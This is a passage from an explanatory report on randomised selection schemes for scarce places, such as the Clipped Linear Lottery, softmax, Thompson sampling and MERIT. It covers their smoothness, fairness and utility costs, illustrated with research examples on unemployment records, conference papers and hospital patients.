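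An equal draw is perfectly smooth, with L = 0, because the scores don't affect anyone's odds. Neither top-k selection nor a partial lottery with sharp edges is smooth for any L. Smoothness alone does not make a scheme fair, since a funder that always chose the first k names on its list would also have L = 0.

In the Clipped Linear Lottery, a person's chance of selection rises linearly with their score, but cannot go below 0 or above 1.

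1. **Score the candidates.** Give each one a utility uᵢ, such as her average review or the model's score.
2. **Set the slope.** Choose L and calculate w = L/(2D), where D is the most that the utilities can change, in total, when reviews change by a total of 1. For an average of r reviews, D is 1/r. For a single model score, D is 1, so w is half of L.
3. **Scale the utilities.** Multiply each one by the slope to get zᵢ = w × uᵢ.
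4. **Fit the number of places.** Find a number b, the same for everyone, such that Σᵢ clip(zᵢ + b) = k. Here "clip" means replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.
5. **Set the chances.** Candidate i's selection probability is clip(zᵢ + b).
6. **Hold the draw.** Select exactly k people with those probabilities.

Step 2 divides by two because the number of places is fixed. When one person's score rises, her own chance goes up by at most w times the increase, and b must then fall until everyone else's chances have dropped by the same total amount.

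A computer can do step 4 by trial and error, since raising b never lowers anyone's chance. An exact alternative is to list every value of b at which someone's chance reaches 0 or 1, find the two neighbouring values between which the total passes k, and interpolate between them.

Goldberg and colleagues illustrate the steps with four candidates, two places and a slope of 2. The value of b that fits is −0.6:

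| Score | 2 × score − 0.6 | Selection probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 or lower | 0 or lower | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 or higher | 1 or higher | 1 |

The probabilities add up to 2 because there are two places. The weakest candidate has no chance, the strongest is certain of a place, and the middle two compete for the other.

The draw includes everyone whose score falls within a range 1/w wide. In the large example, a slope of 4 makes the range 0.25 wide, from 0.625 to 0.875. The same 250 people compete for the same 125 places as in the partial lottery, but their chances now fall gradually from 100% to 0% across the range instead of staying at 50%. The table compares the schemes, with equal odds inside the partial lottery.

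| | Top-k selection | Equal draw | Weighted lottery | Partial lottery | Clipped Linear Lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance at rank 1 | 100% | 25% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance at rank 200 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 50% | 70% |
| Chance at rank 300 | 0 | 25% | 35% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance at rank 500 | 0 | 25% | 26% | 0 | 0 |
| Chance at rank 1,000 | 0 | 25% | 0.03% | 0 | 0 |
| Places going to people below the boundary | 0 | 188 | 147 | 63 | 31 |

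Neighbours in the ranking now differ in their chance of selection by less than half a percentage point. If retraining the model moved every score by up to 0.01, nobody's chance would change by more than 8 points. The same retraining could lower someone's chance by 50 points under the partial lottery and by 100 points under top-k selection.

This stability leaves people below the boundary worse off, as the last row of the table shows. They get half as many places as in the partial lottery, and the person ranked 370th has a 2% chance instead of 50%. A slope of 2 would raise their total to 63 places, the same as in the partial lottery, but it would spread those places over everyone down to rank 500 and leave almost nobody at the top with a guaranteed place. An organisation that mainly wants to help the people just below the boundary may reasonably prefer the partial lottery, despite its edges.

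Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, adding a place never lowers anyone's chance, which is not true of some existing designs. Adding the same number to every score leaves everyone's chance unchanged, because b adjusts, so the scores don't need a meaningful zero. But equal gaps in score do need to mean roughly the same thing along the whole scale. If a new model spreads the same people's scores more widely, the organisation has to choose the slope again.

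One person's chance still depends on everyone else's score. In *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection*, Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues (2020) studied an earlier form of the scheme and gave an example with two places and four candidates, who score 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With a slope of 1, their chances are 0.125, 0.325, 0.625 and 0.925. If the weakest candidate's score rises to 0.3, her chance more than doubles, to 0.275, and each of the others loses 0.05. The total expected utility falls slightly, from 1.3175 to 1.2975, although one score has risen and none has fallen. An organisation therefore can't tell applicants their exact odds until it has scored the whole pool.

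### How much utility a smooth lottery gives up

Goldberg and colleagues measure lost utility as the total utility of the k best candidates minus the expected total under the lottery. For the Clipped Linear Lottery, they prove that this loss is never more than

k(1 − k/n)D/(2L), which equals k(1 − k/n)/(4w).

A steeper slope lowers the limit because it leaves less to chance. In their four-candidate example, the limit is 0.125. The actual loss is 0.06, because a fifth of the time the lottery replaces a candidate who scores 0.7 with one who scores 0.4. In the large example with a slope of 4, the limit is a total of 11.7, or about 0.047 per place. The actual loss is about 0.010 per place, because evenly spread scores are far from the worst case.

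They also prove that no other smooth scheme can do much better in the worst case. When utility is the average review or a single score, every L-smooth scheme loses at least k(1 − k/n)²D/(2L) on some set of scores, unless L is very small. This is the earlier limit multiplied by 1 − k/n, so a better scheme could reduce the worst-case loss by at most a quarter when a quarter of the pool is selected, and by at most a tenth when a tenth is selected.

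Bairaktari and colleagues reach the same scheme from a fairness rule. They require that the difference between two people's chances never exceed the difference between their scores. Among schemes that obey this rule, the Clipped Linear Lottery with a slope of 1 has the highest expected utility. The fairness rule concerns different people in one pool, whereas smoothness concerns the same people before and after a change. Neither property implies the other, so it counts in the scheme's favour that it does well on both.

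The best-known alternative is *softmax* sampling. It fills one place at a time, like the weighted lottery, but weights each person by exp(uᵢ/τ) instead of by her score, where τ is the *temperature*. A high temperature gives everyone nearly equal chances, and a low one makes the draw nearly the same as top-k selection. Softmax is smooth too, and it gives everyone some chance.

Softmax's drawback is that it gives part of the chance of selection to people far below the boundary. Goldberg and colleagues prove an upper limit on the utility it loses. For the same L, this limit grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and in the large example it is about 14 times the upper limit for the Clipped Linear Lottery. The actual gap between the two methods may be much smaller. In their simulations on all three sets of reviews, the Clipped Linear Lottery lost less utility than Softmax at every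 level of smoothness, but the difference shrank when the lottery selected a third or half of the candidates.

In the small example, the two methods have nearly the same expected utility. At a temperature of 0.3, softmax gives the three people chances of 0.95, 0.76 and 0.30, with an expected utility of 0.697. A Clipped Linear Lottery with the same smoothness guarantee gives them chances of 1, 0.68 and 0.32, with an expected utility of 0.703. When the difference is this small, an organisation might well choose softmax to give everyone some chance of selection.

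### Drawing exactly k people with the chosen chances

The obvious way to select people with these probabilities is to toss a weighted coin for each one, but the number of winners then varies. With 1,000 people and a 25% chance each, the agency would usually select between 223 and 277 people for its 250 places. Berger and Tillé (2009), in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities*, say that survey statisticians rarely use this method because the varying sample size makes the cost of a survey unpredictable.

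Statistical offices often use *systematic sampling* instead, because it is simple and always selects the right number:

1. Put the people in random order.
2. Lay their selection probabilities end to end along a line. Since the probabilities add up to k, the line is k units long.
3. Pick a random number u between 0 and 1.
4. Select the people whose stretches of the line contain the points u, u + 1, u + 2 and so on, up to u + k − 1.

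If the random order leaves the four candidates in order of their chances (0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1), the first takes up no space, the second has the stretch from 0 to 0.2, the third from 0.2 to 1, and the fourth from 1 to 2. If u is 0.13, the points are 0.13 and 1.13, so the second and fourth candidates win. If u is 0.2 or more, the third and fourth win. The second candidate therefore wins 20% of the time, the third 80% and the fourth always. Nobody can win twice, because the points are one unit apart and no stretch is longer than that.

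The random order in the first step comes from a procedure whose mathematics Hartley and Rao worked out in *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities and without Replacement* (1962). Without the random order, the draw would still give each person the correct chance, but the results could look rigged. Suppose an agency ran the partial lottery, with 250 people at 50% each, on a list sorted by score. If u were below 0.5, everyone in an odd position would win, and otherwise everyone in an even position would. Only two outcomes would be possible, and two neighbours on the list could never both get a place. Anyone who controlled the order could decide which people win or lose together.

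Berger and Tillé count more than 50 published methods for drawing with unequal chances, and some of them only approximate the intended probabilities. Ordinary software can also produce the wrong probabilities. The standard sampling function in R, a widely used statistics program, takes a list of weights and fills one place at a time. Dicko and Lumley, in *Enhancing sample.int for unequal probability sampling*, tested it with 12 items weighted from 1 to 12 and four places. Over 10,000 draws, the item with weight 12 was selected 56.1% of the time instead of the intended 61.5%, and the item with weight 1 was selected 5.9% of the time instead of 5.1%.

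Mistakes of this size matter more when someone is supposed to have a guaranteed place. If a programmer gave that function the four-candidate probabilities as weights, the strongest candidate, whose chance should be 100%, would lose one draw in nine. *Another way to not sample without replacement* (2024) notes that the same flattened odds result from a popular shortcut for large datasets, which raises a random number to the power of 1/weight for each person and takes the k largest results. A simple safeguard is to run the draw 10,000 times on test data and compare each person's win rate with her intended chance.

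### Matching the scheme to the aim

The main choice is whether the people at the bottom of the ranking should have any chance. A partial lottery excludes them unless n′ is large enough to include them. The Clipped Linear Lottery usually excludes them too, but a small slope, w, can give them a chance. If nobody's chance reaches 1, the lowest scorer's chance is k/n − w × (average score − lowest score), provided this is above zero. In the large example, a slope of 0.4 would give everyone a chance, from 5% at the bottom to 45% at the top.

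An organisation can also combine schemes. It could fill 230 of the 250 places with a Clipped Linear Lottery and the other 20 with an equal draw among the 770 people still waiting. That would give even the person ranked last a 2.6% chance, more than 80 times her chance in the weighted lottery. Most of the top scorers would still have guaranteed places.

| Aim | Scheme | Chance for the lowest-ranked person | Main drawback |
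| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everyone who is eligible alike | Equal draw | Yes, k/n | The strongest person is as likely to lose as the weakest |
| Give higher scores better odds and leave nobody out | Weighted lottery, one place at a time | Yes if her score is above zero, but it may be tiny | The odds are flatter than the scores and depend on where the scale starts |
| Make chances exactly proportional to scores | Fixed probabilities with systematic sampling | Yes if her score is above zero, but it may be tiny | Zero on the scale has to mean no claim |
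| Help people just below the boundary with a rule that is easy to explain | Partial lottery | No, unless the draw extends to the whole pool | Chances jump at both edges of the draw |
| Keep small changes in scores from mattering much, at little cost | Clipped Linear Lottery | Only with a gentle slope | People just below the boundary gain less than in a partial lottery with the same people in the draw |
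| Have smooth odds and leave nobody out | Softmax sampling | Yes, but it may be tiny | It usually gives up more utility than the Clipped Linear Lottery |

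## Setting the odds from how unsure the model is

The schemes so far start from people's scores, so two people with the same score usually get the same odds. But some scores are based on much better evidence than others. An organisation can allow for this by basing a person's odds on how likely she is to belong in the top k, given the uncertainty in her score.

### Equal scores, unequal evidence

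Suppose an agency scores people by the share of past trainees with the same features who succeeded. One applicant matches 100 past trainees, 60 of whom succeeded, and another matches five, three of whom succeeded, so both score 0.6. But the true success rate for people like the first applicant is probably between 0.50 and 0.70, while for people like the second it could be from about 0.15 to 0.95.

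The table shows how much this matters if the decision boundary is at 0.75. It assumes that every success rate was equally likely before the agency looked at its records.

| Past trainees with the same features | Score | Chance that the true rate is above 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 of 100 succeeded | 0.6 | under 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 succeeded | 0.6 | 17% |
| 90 of 100 succeeded | 0.9 | over 99.9% |
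| 9 of 10 succeeded | 0.9 | 80% |

When a lottery sets odds from the model's uncertainty, having little data about people raises the odds of those below the selection cutoff and lowers the odds of those above it. Both effects occur in groups with few past records, so the strongest members of these groups may lose chances to the weaker members.

Unusual features cause a similar problem even when the dataset is large. If nearly all past trainees were under 40, the model has little data for predicting how a 58-year-old will do, but her score looks no different from one based on plenty of data.

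Equally accurate models can also disagree about a person. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on this problem and traces it to developers' choices, such as which records to keep, which features to use, and even which random number starts the training. Changing one of these may leave overall accuracy the same but move individuals across the decision boundary. According to Jain and colleagues, some people's predictions change radically when one other person's record is added to or removed from the training data.

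Ganesh and his co-authors distinguish this kind of ignorance, which better data can reduce, from unpredictability that remains even with better data. If 60 of 100 trainees with matching records succeed, we can't predict which 60 by collecting more records of the same kind. The methods below mostly deal with ignorance.

### Retraining the model and counting votes

One way to find out how much a person's place in the ranking depends on the particular training data is to train the model again on different samples. Jain and colleagues turn the results into a lottery:

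1. Train 11 versions of the model, each on a random half of the training data.
2. Score the whole pool with each version and record its top k.
3. Give a place to everyone who is in the top k of all 11 versions.
4. Fill the remaining places one at a time with a weighted lottery among the people who are in the top k of at least one version. A person's weight is the share of versions that put her there.

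Suppose that there are three places, and that five people are in the top three of at least one version.

| Person | Versions with her in the top three | Share of versions | Chance of a place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 9 | 82% | 75% |
| C | 8 | 73% | 71% |
| D | 4 | 36% | 42% |
| E | 1 | 9% | 11% |

The last two columns differ because filling places one at a time evens out the odds, as in any weighted lottery. An organisation could avoid this by using the shares directly as selection probabilities. The shares always add up to the number of places, because every version picks exactly k people.

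Eleven versions are too few to find everyone who has some chance of being selected. If 5% of all possible versions would select a person, there is a 57% chance that none of the 11 does. With 100 versions, that chance falls below 1%, and training the extra versions takes little computation for the simple models that many agencies use.

The number of places that go into this draw depends on how unstable the model is, not on a decision by the organisation. With Swiss unemployment records, the share of places in the draw ranged from 14% with logistic regression, a stable method, to 74% with single decision trees. An agency that switched to a less stable model would therefore get a bigger lottery, even if it didn't intend to.

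The paper's pseudocode differs from its main text. It counts a vote whenever a version's score for a person exceeds the main model's cutoff, and it weights the draw by the main model's scores instead of the votes. With a common cutoff, more than k people could get all 11 votes, which can't happen if each version picks its own top k.

### Drawing among people unlike the training data

Retrained versions can all make the same mistake about a person. In the Swiss records, Jain and colleagues found two people with unusual features whom every version scored wrongly, one very high and the other very low. The researchers therefore propose a separate method for outliers using *conformal prediction*, which measures how unusual a new case is by comparing it with known cases held back from training.

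1. Set aside some past records as a calibration set, and train the model on the rest.
2. Give each person in the calibration set a novelty score, such as her average distance from the people in the training data, measured across all their features.
3. Calculate the same novelty score for each applicant.
4. Work out the applicant's p-value. Count the people in the calibration set who are at least as unusual as she is, add one, and divide by the size of the calibration set plus one.
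5. Flag everyone whose p-value is at or below a chosen limit, α. Jain and colleagues use 0.2.
6. Rank the pool as usual. People in the top k without a flag keep their places. The places that would have gone to flagged people go into an equal draw among everyone with a flag.

When α is 0.2, the method flags about 20% of applicants if they resemble past cases. It does so even in a very uniform pool, because it always picks out the most unusual fifth. The distances also depend on units, so income in francs would outweigh age in years unless the organisation first puts all the features on a common scale.

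A more serious weakness is that flagged people as a group get no more places than before. In the Swiss trial, they would have got only 1 to 3% of the places under top-k selection. For an agency with 250 places and 1,000 applicants, that is three to eight places for about 200 people. An unusual person with a top score would go from a guaranteed place to a chance of 1 to 4%, while ordinary people with top scores would lose nothing. If the agency doesn't trust its scores for unusual people, it has more reason to give them the same average chance as everyone else, which in this example would mean setting aside 50 places for them.

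### Odds that match the chance of belonging in the top k

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, base the odds on a fairness axiom, which they do not think can be proved. Under this axiom, if A has at least as much merit as B with probability ρ, a fair rule should treat A at least as well as B with at least that probability. If two applicants' grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8 make the first 60% likely to be the better one, the first should come out ahead 60% of the time and the second 40%, because always choosing the first would treat weak evidence as conclusive.

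For larger pools, they start from the *posterior distribution*, which gives the probability of each value that people's merits might have in light of the evidence. They call a way of ranking *φ-fair* if, for every person x and every number k,

P(x gets a rank in the top k) ≥ φ × P(x truly belongs in the top k).

The policymaker chooses φ, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the decision-maker can rank people in any order. At 1, a person who has a 17% chance of belonging in the top 250 must have at least a 17% chance of being placed there. The chance can't be higher than 17% either, because the chances of belonging and the chances of being placed each add up to 250 across the pool, so anything extra for one person would push someone else below their minimum.

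*Thompson sampling* produces exactly these odds:

1. Draw one plausible value for each person's merit from the posterior distribution.
2. Rank people by the values drawn.
3. Give the places to the top k.

The merits drawn for different people sometimes need to vary together. If two students took the same class and its teacher marked generously, both grades are too high, so the draw should lower both students' merits.

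Broome gives the weaker claimant a chance because she has a claim, even if everyone knows that it is weaker, whereas Thompson sampling gives her a chance only because her claim might be stronger. If an agency knew everyone's merit exactly, Thompson sampling would become top-k selection, and the person ranked 251st would have no chance.

A fully fair rule depends only on the order of people's merits, not the gaps between them. Suppose one research proposal is certain to have a merit of 1, and another has a 1% chance of a merit of 200 and is otherwise worthless. The second has twice the expected merit, but a fully fair rule can choose it only 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues reply that a funder who wants to support such unlikely successes should redefine merit, for instance as the probability of a major discovery.

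### Giving up some fairness for better choices

A decision-maker may want to set φ below 1. The simplest compromise is to use Thompson sampling with probability φ and the best ranking otherwise. This is always φ-fair, but it can give up more utility than necessary.

Singh and colleagues show this with three people and two places. The first person is certain to be suitable, and each of the others has an even chance. The best ranking always selects the first person and chooses between the others at random, which gives an average of 1.5 suitable people. Thompson sampling gives 1.46, because it sometimes passes over the first person when all three are suitable in a draw. The best ranking is already φ-fair for every φ up to 6/7, so a policymaker who asked for 6/7 and used the mixture would run Thompson sampling six times out of seven unnecessarily.

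A *linear program*, a standard calculation for finding the best value of a total within a set of limits, avoids this waste. It sets each person's chance of getting each rank so that expected utility is as high as the φ-fair minimums allow. A second calculation turns those chances into a lottery over complete rankings. Standard software can do this for several hundred people.

An organisation that has k identical places and doesn't care who ranks first can skip the program. It estimates each person's chance of belonging in the top k by drawing merits many times and counting how often that person lands there. It multiplies each chance by φ to set the person's minimum odds of selection. It then raises the odds to 100% for the person with the highest expected merit, then for the next, until everyone's odds add up to k. This gives the best expected utility, but it moves chances around only among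 the top k. People below the decision boundary get exactly φ times their chance of belonging in the top k, as in the simple mixture. The choice of φ therefore matters much more to someone worried about exclusion than the choice between these two methods.

A fair rule can also give the decision-maker a stronger reason to collect better data. In another of the paper's examples, a job site recommends one candidate. It knows that a majority candidate has a merit of 1, and that one of n minority candidates has slightly more merit and the others have none, but not which one is best. Suppose n is 10 and the best minority candidate's merit is 1.1. An unrestricted site recommends the majority candidate and would gain only 0.1 from finding the best minority candidate. A site that must be fully fair has to choose among the ten at random, which gives it an average merit of 0.11, so it would gain 0.99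 from the same information. Until it has that information, it recommends a candidate with no merit nine times out of ten. Singh and colleagues leave open whether fairness always strengthens the incentive.

### Two tests, on films and on conference papers

Singh and colleagues first tested their methods on MovieLens, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings. For each of 18 genres, they ranked random sets of 40 films, using only a tenth of the ratings so that the films' quality was uncertain. They scored the rankings with NDCG, a standard measure that gives most weight to the top of the list. Full Thompson sampling lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point compared with the best ranking. In the most extreme settings they tried, the drop was at most 2%, which they say the industry would consider quite substantial. The linear program did better than the simple mixture, especially when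 φ was high.

These losses may understate the losses for jobs or training places. A film that drops from eighth to twelfth on a list still gets some viewers, but a person who drops from 250th to 251st when there are 250 places gets no place at all.

For the second test, which used real people, the researchers ran a system that recommended papers to participants at KDD 2020, a data-mining conference held online. The system randomly assigned each user either a ranking by estimated relevance or one drawn by Thompson sampling. Of the 923 people who signed up, 213 in the estimated-relevance group and 248 in the Thompson sampling group used the system.

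The draw spread exposure more evenly. It roughly halved the number of papers with the least exposure. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all papers get equal exposure, fell from 0.330 to 0.300. Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations.

| Average per user | Best ranking | Thompson sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstracts read | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar | 1.44 | 0.85 |
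| PDFs read | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks added | 0.32 | 0.61 |

People who got the random rankings read 28% fewer abstracts and put 41% fewer papers in their calendars. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not appear to hurt users much. But the test had so few users that it could easily have missed a real harm.

The researchers also chose the amount of uncertainty themselves. They reasoned that every accepted paper must interest somebody, so they made the range for each paper wide enough that at least one user had a realistic chance of seeing it near the top. Whether this approach is fair depends largely on such choices. Singh and colleagues think it should, because people can then argue openly about what the evidence shows. For example, a university that believes private tutoring raises rich applicants' test scores should build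 that belief into the distribution of their merits instead of quietly deducting points.

### Ranges instead of probabilities

Goldberg and colleagues prove that when an organisation has a full posterior distribution, some fixed choice always has at least as much expected utility as any lottery. A lottery's expected utility is an average over the choices it could produce, and the best of those choices is at least as good as the average. Singh and colleagues would accept this, because they use the lottery for fairness. Goldberg and colleagues want a lottery that also serves the decision-maker, so they drop the assumption that the decision-maker knows the probabilities.

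Their method, MERIT, needs only a range of plausible scores for each candidate. A funder can use the candidate's lowest and highest review scores. If a review is missing, the funder can calculate the average twice, filling the gap with the lowest possible score and then the highest. An organisation with a predictive model could use the range of scores from several reasonable models. The organisation can tell which of two candidates is better only when one's range is entirely above the other's.

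MERIT sets the odds so that, under the least favourable ranking the ranges allow, the lottery selects as many of the true top k as possible on average. If two candidates with overlapping ranges compete for one place, a fixed rule could pick the worse one and so select none of the true top k. A coin toss picks the better one half the time, whichever candidate that is.

The method adds a condition called *ex post validity*. If A's range is entirely above B's, B can't get a place unless A gets one too. A lottery with equal odds for everyone above a minimum standard breaks this condition, since it can choose a clearly worse candidate over a clearly better one.

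The Swiss National Science Foundation also uses ranges, but differently. It draws a line at the kth-best estimate and holds a lottery among the proposals whose ranges include that line. Suppose that three proposals compete for one award:

| Proposal | Range | Estimate | Chance under the Swiss procedure | Chance under MERIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.75 | 100% | 50% |
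| B | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |

The Swiss procedure rejects B because B's range ends below 0.75, even though B could be better than A. MERIT gives B a chance, but arguably too large a chance, since the ranges overlap only between 0.60 and 0.70 and most people would bet on A. MERIT ignores the size of the overlap, so it treats slight doubt the same as complete ignorance.

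In simulations with data from the Swiss foundation and two machine learning conferences, MERIT did about as well as existing methods on average and much better in the worst case. A laptop can run it on more than 10,000 candidates in less than five minutes.

The width of the ranges determines how large the lottery is. If all the ranges overlap one another, there is no basis for preferring any candidate. If they are very narrow, MERIT becomes top-k selection. Between these extremes, a small change in one score can create or remove an overlap, which is why MERIT did badly in the stability tests described earlier. Goldberg and colleagues recommend MERIT to funders who don't trust the numbers on their review scale, and the Clipped Linear Lottery to those who mainly want to limit the influence of any single score. A funder can have both guarantees if it treats one candidate as clearly better than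 another only when the gap between their scores is at least as wide as the span of scores over which the Clipped Linear Lottery's odds rise from 0 to 100%.

### Drawing a model instead of a person

Creel and Hellman propose drawing one of several equally good models at random. For any one person, this gives the same odds as using vote shares. In the earlier example, four of the 11 versions select person D, so drawing one version and selecting its top three gives her a 36% chance.

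Drawing one model for the whole round has the advantage of applying a single standard to everyone. The organisation can tell each person where the chosen model ranked her, which it can't do when it draws people separately. But people ranked highly by the same models are selected or rejected together. If half the models rely on a feature that most rural applicants lack, one draw could exclude nearly all of them.

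As with draws among people, each decision-maker needs its own draw. If D applies to three employers and their vendor draws one of the 11 versions for all of them, she has a 64% chance of getting nothing. Separate draws would lower that chance to 26%.

Ganesh and colleagues think that controlled randomness can be acceptable, or even necessary, in hiring, where an applicant can try other companies. They are more worried about arbitrary decisions in law and medicine, where a person often gets one decision and has no equivalent alternative. But using one fixed model to allocate scarce treatment doesn't remove the arbitrariness. If several models were equally good and the developer kept the one that a random starting number happened to produce, chance has already decided who gets treated, without the patients knowing.

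### People whom every good model ranks low

Picking a model at random helps only people whom at least one good model would select. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how many suitable people this leaves out. Researchers call the set of good models the *Rashomon set*. It contains every model whose error on past data is at most a small amount ε above that of the best model.

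The paper compares the choices these models make with all the choices that would have worked equally well. It calls any selection of k people an *allocation*, and measures its utility as the share of selected people who are qualified. *Allocation multiplicity* means that many allocations have nearly the same utility. If n′ of n people are qualified and a model selects k′ of them for k places, the number of allocations with exactly the same utility is

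C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. In the paper's example, ten people compete for five places, six of them are qualified, and a model selects four of the six. There are 15 ways to choose four qualified people from six and four ways to choose the remaining person, which makes 60 equally good allocations. Two models can find at most two of them. With 100 people, half of them qualified, and 25 places, of which 21 go to qualified people, the number is about 2 × 10¹⁹.

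Varying the selection is harder than such figures make it look. Nobody knows in advance who is qualified, so a decision-maker can't simply pick one of the 60. If it chose five of the ten people at random, it would do as well as the model or better only 26% of the time.

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues used hospital records from the programme of extra care described earlier, partly synthetic to protect patients. A patient counted as qualified if she would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. The researchers simulated 250 pools of 1,000 patients for each combination of places and qualified patients, and created varied models in four ways:

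- They built simple scoring systems from different sets of features.
- They trained neural networks on different samples of the data.
- They shuffled the order of the training data and saved the network at different stages of training, a cheap substitute for training many networks.
- They deliberately altered the internal weights of a trained network until its error reached the limit.

Each method usually produced around 1,000 or more models with nearly equal error. The table shows the share of qualified patients rejected by all of a method's models. The third column, calculated from the paper's averages, shows the share rejected by a typical single model.

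| Places per 100 patients | Qualified patients per 100 | Refused by one model | Different features | Different samples | Shuffled data | Altered weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 55 | 82% | 46% | 59% | 78% | 81% |
| 25 | 55 | 57% | 22% | 31% | 51% | 54% |
| 25 | 32 | 32% | 10% | 16% | 29% | 27% |
| 50 | 55 | 18% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 14% |

For example, with 25 places and 32 qualified patients per 100, a single model refused about 32% of the qualified patients. Using different features gave about two thirds of those refused a chance with some other model, while shuffling the data did so for only about one in ten.

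Even these figures make the models look better than they are, because a single vote out of 1,000 removes a patient from the count. Two models chosen at random gave a patient the same result about 95% of the time or more, compared with around 75% for two allocations chosen at random from the full set of equally good ones.

Jain and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. None of the models used race as a feature, but among equally sick patients, all the good models gave black patients lower predictions than white patients. Retraining on a new sample doesn't correct a bias that runs through the whole dataset. Ganesh and colleagues' account of developers' choices helps explain why the methods differ so much. A new random order changes only an arbitrary choice. Developers often choose the features, the source of the records and the definition of success out of habit or convenience,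 and every version trained on those choices has the same blind spots.

Methods based on disagreement between models therefore can't reach people whom every model ranks low. In the vote-counting lottery, these people get no votes. MERIT excludes them if their ranges, taken from the same models, lie below those of at least k others. Thompson sampling gives them almost no chance if the posterior distribution is narrow and wrong. The outlier method can reach some of them, but only if their features are unusual, and a patient whose records understate her illness may have ordinary features.

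To reach people its models never select, an organisation can train some models on information the current ones lack, such as a work sample, an interview or a medical measure that doesn't depend on past spending, instead of retraining the old ones with new random numbers. It can also give people a chance that doesn't depend on any model selecting them. In the hospital simulation with 25 places and 55 qualified patients per 100, a weighted lottery across the whole pool gave a patient the same result in two random draws only 73% of the time, but it selected fewer qualified patients. As a smaller step, the organisation could reserve a few places, like the 20 out of 250 suggested earlier, for an equal draw among everyone still waiting. This works alongside any of the methods in this section.

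## What a lottery costs and how much exclusion it removes

Each person whom a lottery admits from below the decision boundary displaces someone above it, so if the model's scores predict success at all, fewer of the people selected will succeed. Before choosing a scheme, an organisation needs to estimate how many successes it would give up and how many more people would get at least one place.

### The cost of a draw

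Suppose an organisation fills k − k′ places by rank and draws lots for the other k′, with equal odds, among the next n′ people. The draw changes only who gets those k′ places, which top-k selection would have given to the k′ people just above the boundary. If utility is precision, the share of selected people who succeed, the draw lowers it on average by

cost = (k′/k) × (A − G).

Here A is the success rate of the people who would otherwise have had those k′ places, and G is the success rate of everyone in the draw.

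In the running example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, suppose that half of the 250 places go into a draw among the people ranked 126th to 375th. Then A is 0.8125 and G is 0.75, so the cost is 0.5 × (0.8125 − 0.75), or about 3.1 percentage points. The decision-maker gets about 211 successes from its 250 places instead of 219.

If the draw extends equally far above and below the boundary, doubling the share of places in it also doubles the gap between A and G, so the cost quadruples. Drawing lots for a quarter of the places costs 0.8 points, for half costs 3.1 and for all of them costs 12.5. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) derives the same rule for scholarships and customer rewards, assuming that half the people get the reward and that its benefit rises in a straight line with the score. The cost of drawing lots in the middle of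 the ranking is then proportional to the steepness of that line and to the square of the share of people in the draw.

A lottery loses more successes when the model is accurate, because success rates then rise more steeply with rank. A and G are success rates, not scores, so if a model is worthless, people just above the boundary do no better than people just below it, and a draw loses nothing. If the model in the example were half as informative, with success rates running from 0.25 at the bottom of the ranking to 0.75 at the top, every loss calculated above would halve.

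When places are scarcer, a lottery across the whole pool also causes a larger drop in the average score of those selected, because a smaller group of top scorers is further above the pool's average. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, giving everyone an equal chance lowers the average by 25 points when half the pool gets a place, 37.5 when a quarter does and 45 when a tenth does. The drop can shrink with scarcity if the lottery is limited to people near the cutoff. Suppose half the places are filled by lottery, and the number of people entered equals the total number of places. The average then falls by 6.3, 3.1 and 1.3 points at the same three selection rates, because the people entered have closer scores when there are fewer places.

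### Simulated pools

Jain and colleagues simulated pools of 1,000 people, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. They tried scores that were evenly spread, bunched in the middle, bunched at both ends, mostly low, or mostly high. They treated each score as the person's true chance of success, and in some runs they added small random errors so that each decision-maker saw slightly different scores.

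A weighted lottery across the whole pool greatly reduced the SER for every shape of score distribution, but it lost more utility as places became scarcer. A partial lottery for half the places, held among as many people as there were places, lost less than 5 points of utility at every selection rate. The loss was about 2% when scores were normally distributed and a quarter of the pool got a place.

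The loss is smaller than in the running example because scores on a bell curve bunch together, so the people ranked 126th to 375th differ less from one another than they would if scores were evenly spread. With the standard deviation of 0.15 used in the simulations, the formula gives a loss of 1.5 points from a starting utility of 69%. An organisation should therefore check how its own outcomes change with rank before relying on someone else's estimate of the loss.

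### Unemployed people, incomes and patients

Jain and colleagues took Swiss unemployment records for 78,294 people who had received no help and trained models to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year. They selected the quarter with the highest predicted risk. On average across three types of model, 63.3% of those selected did stay unemployed for at least a year, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. Selecting people by an equal draw from the whole pool would therefore lower this share by about 19 percentage points.

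Filling half the places by lottery among people near the selection boundary lowered the share of places that went to long-term unemployed people by only 0.8 percentage points. With 250 places, an agency would reach about 158 long-term unemployed people by ranking alone, about 156 with the boundary lottery, and 110 with a lottery that gave everyone an equal chance.

The researchers also tested draws among people on whom retrained models disagree (resampling) and among people with unusual features (outliers). The table compares how many points of precision each draw lost with the loss from a boundary draw with the same number of places and people.

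| Method | Model | Share of places drawn | Loss | Loss from a boundary draw of the same size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling | Logistic regression | 14% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Resampling | Random forest | 32% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
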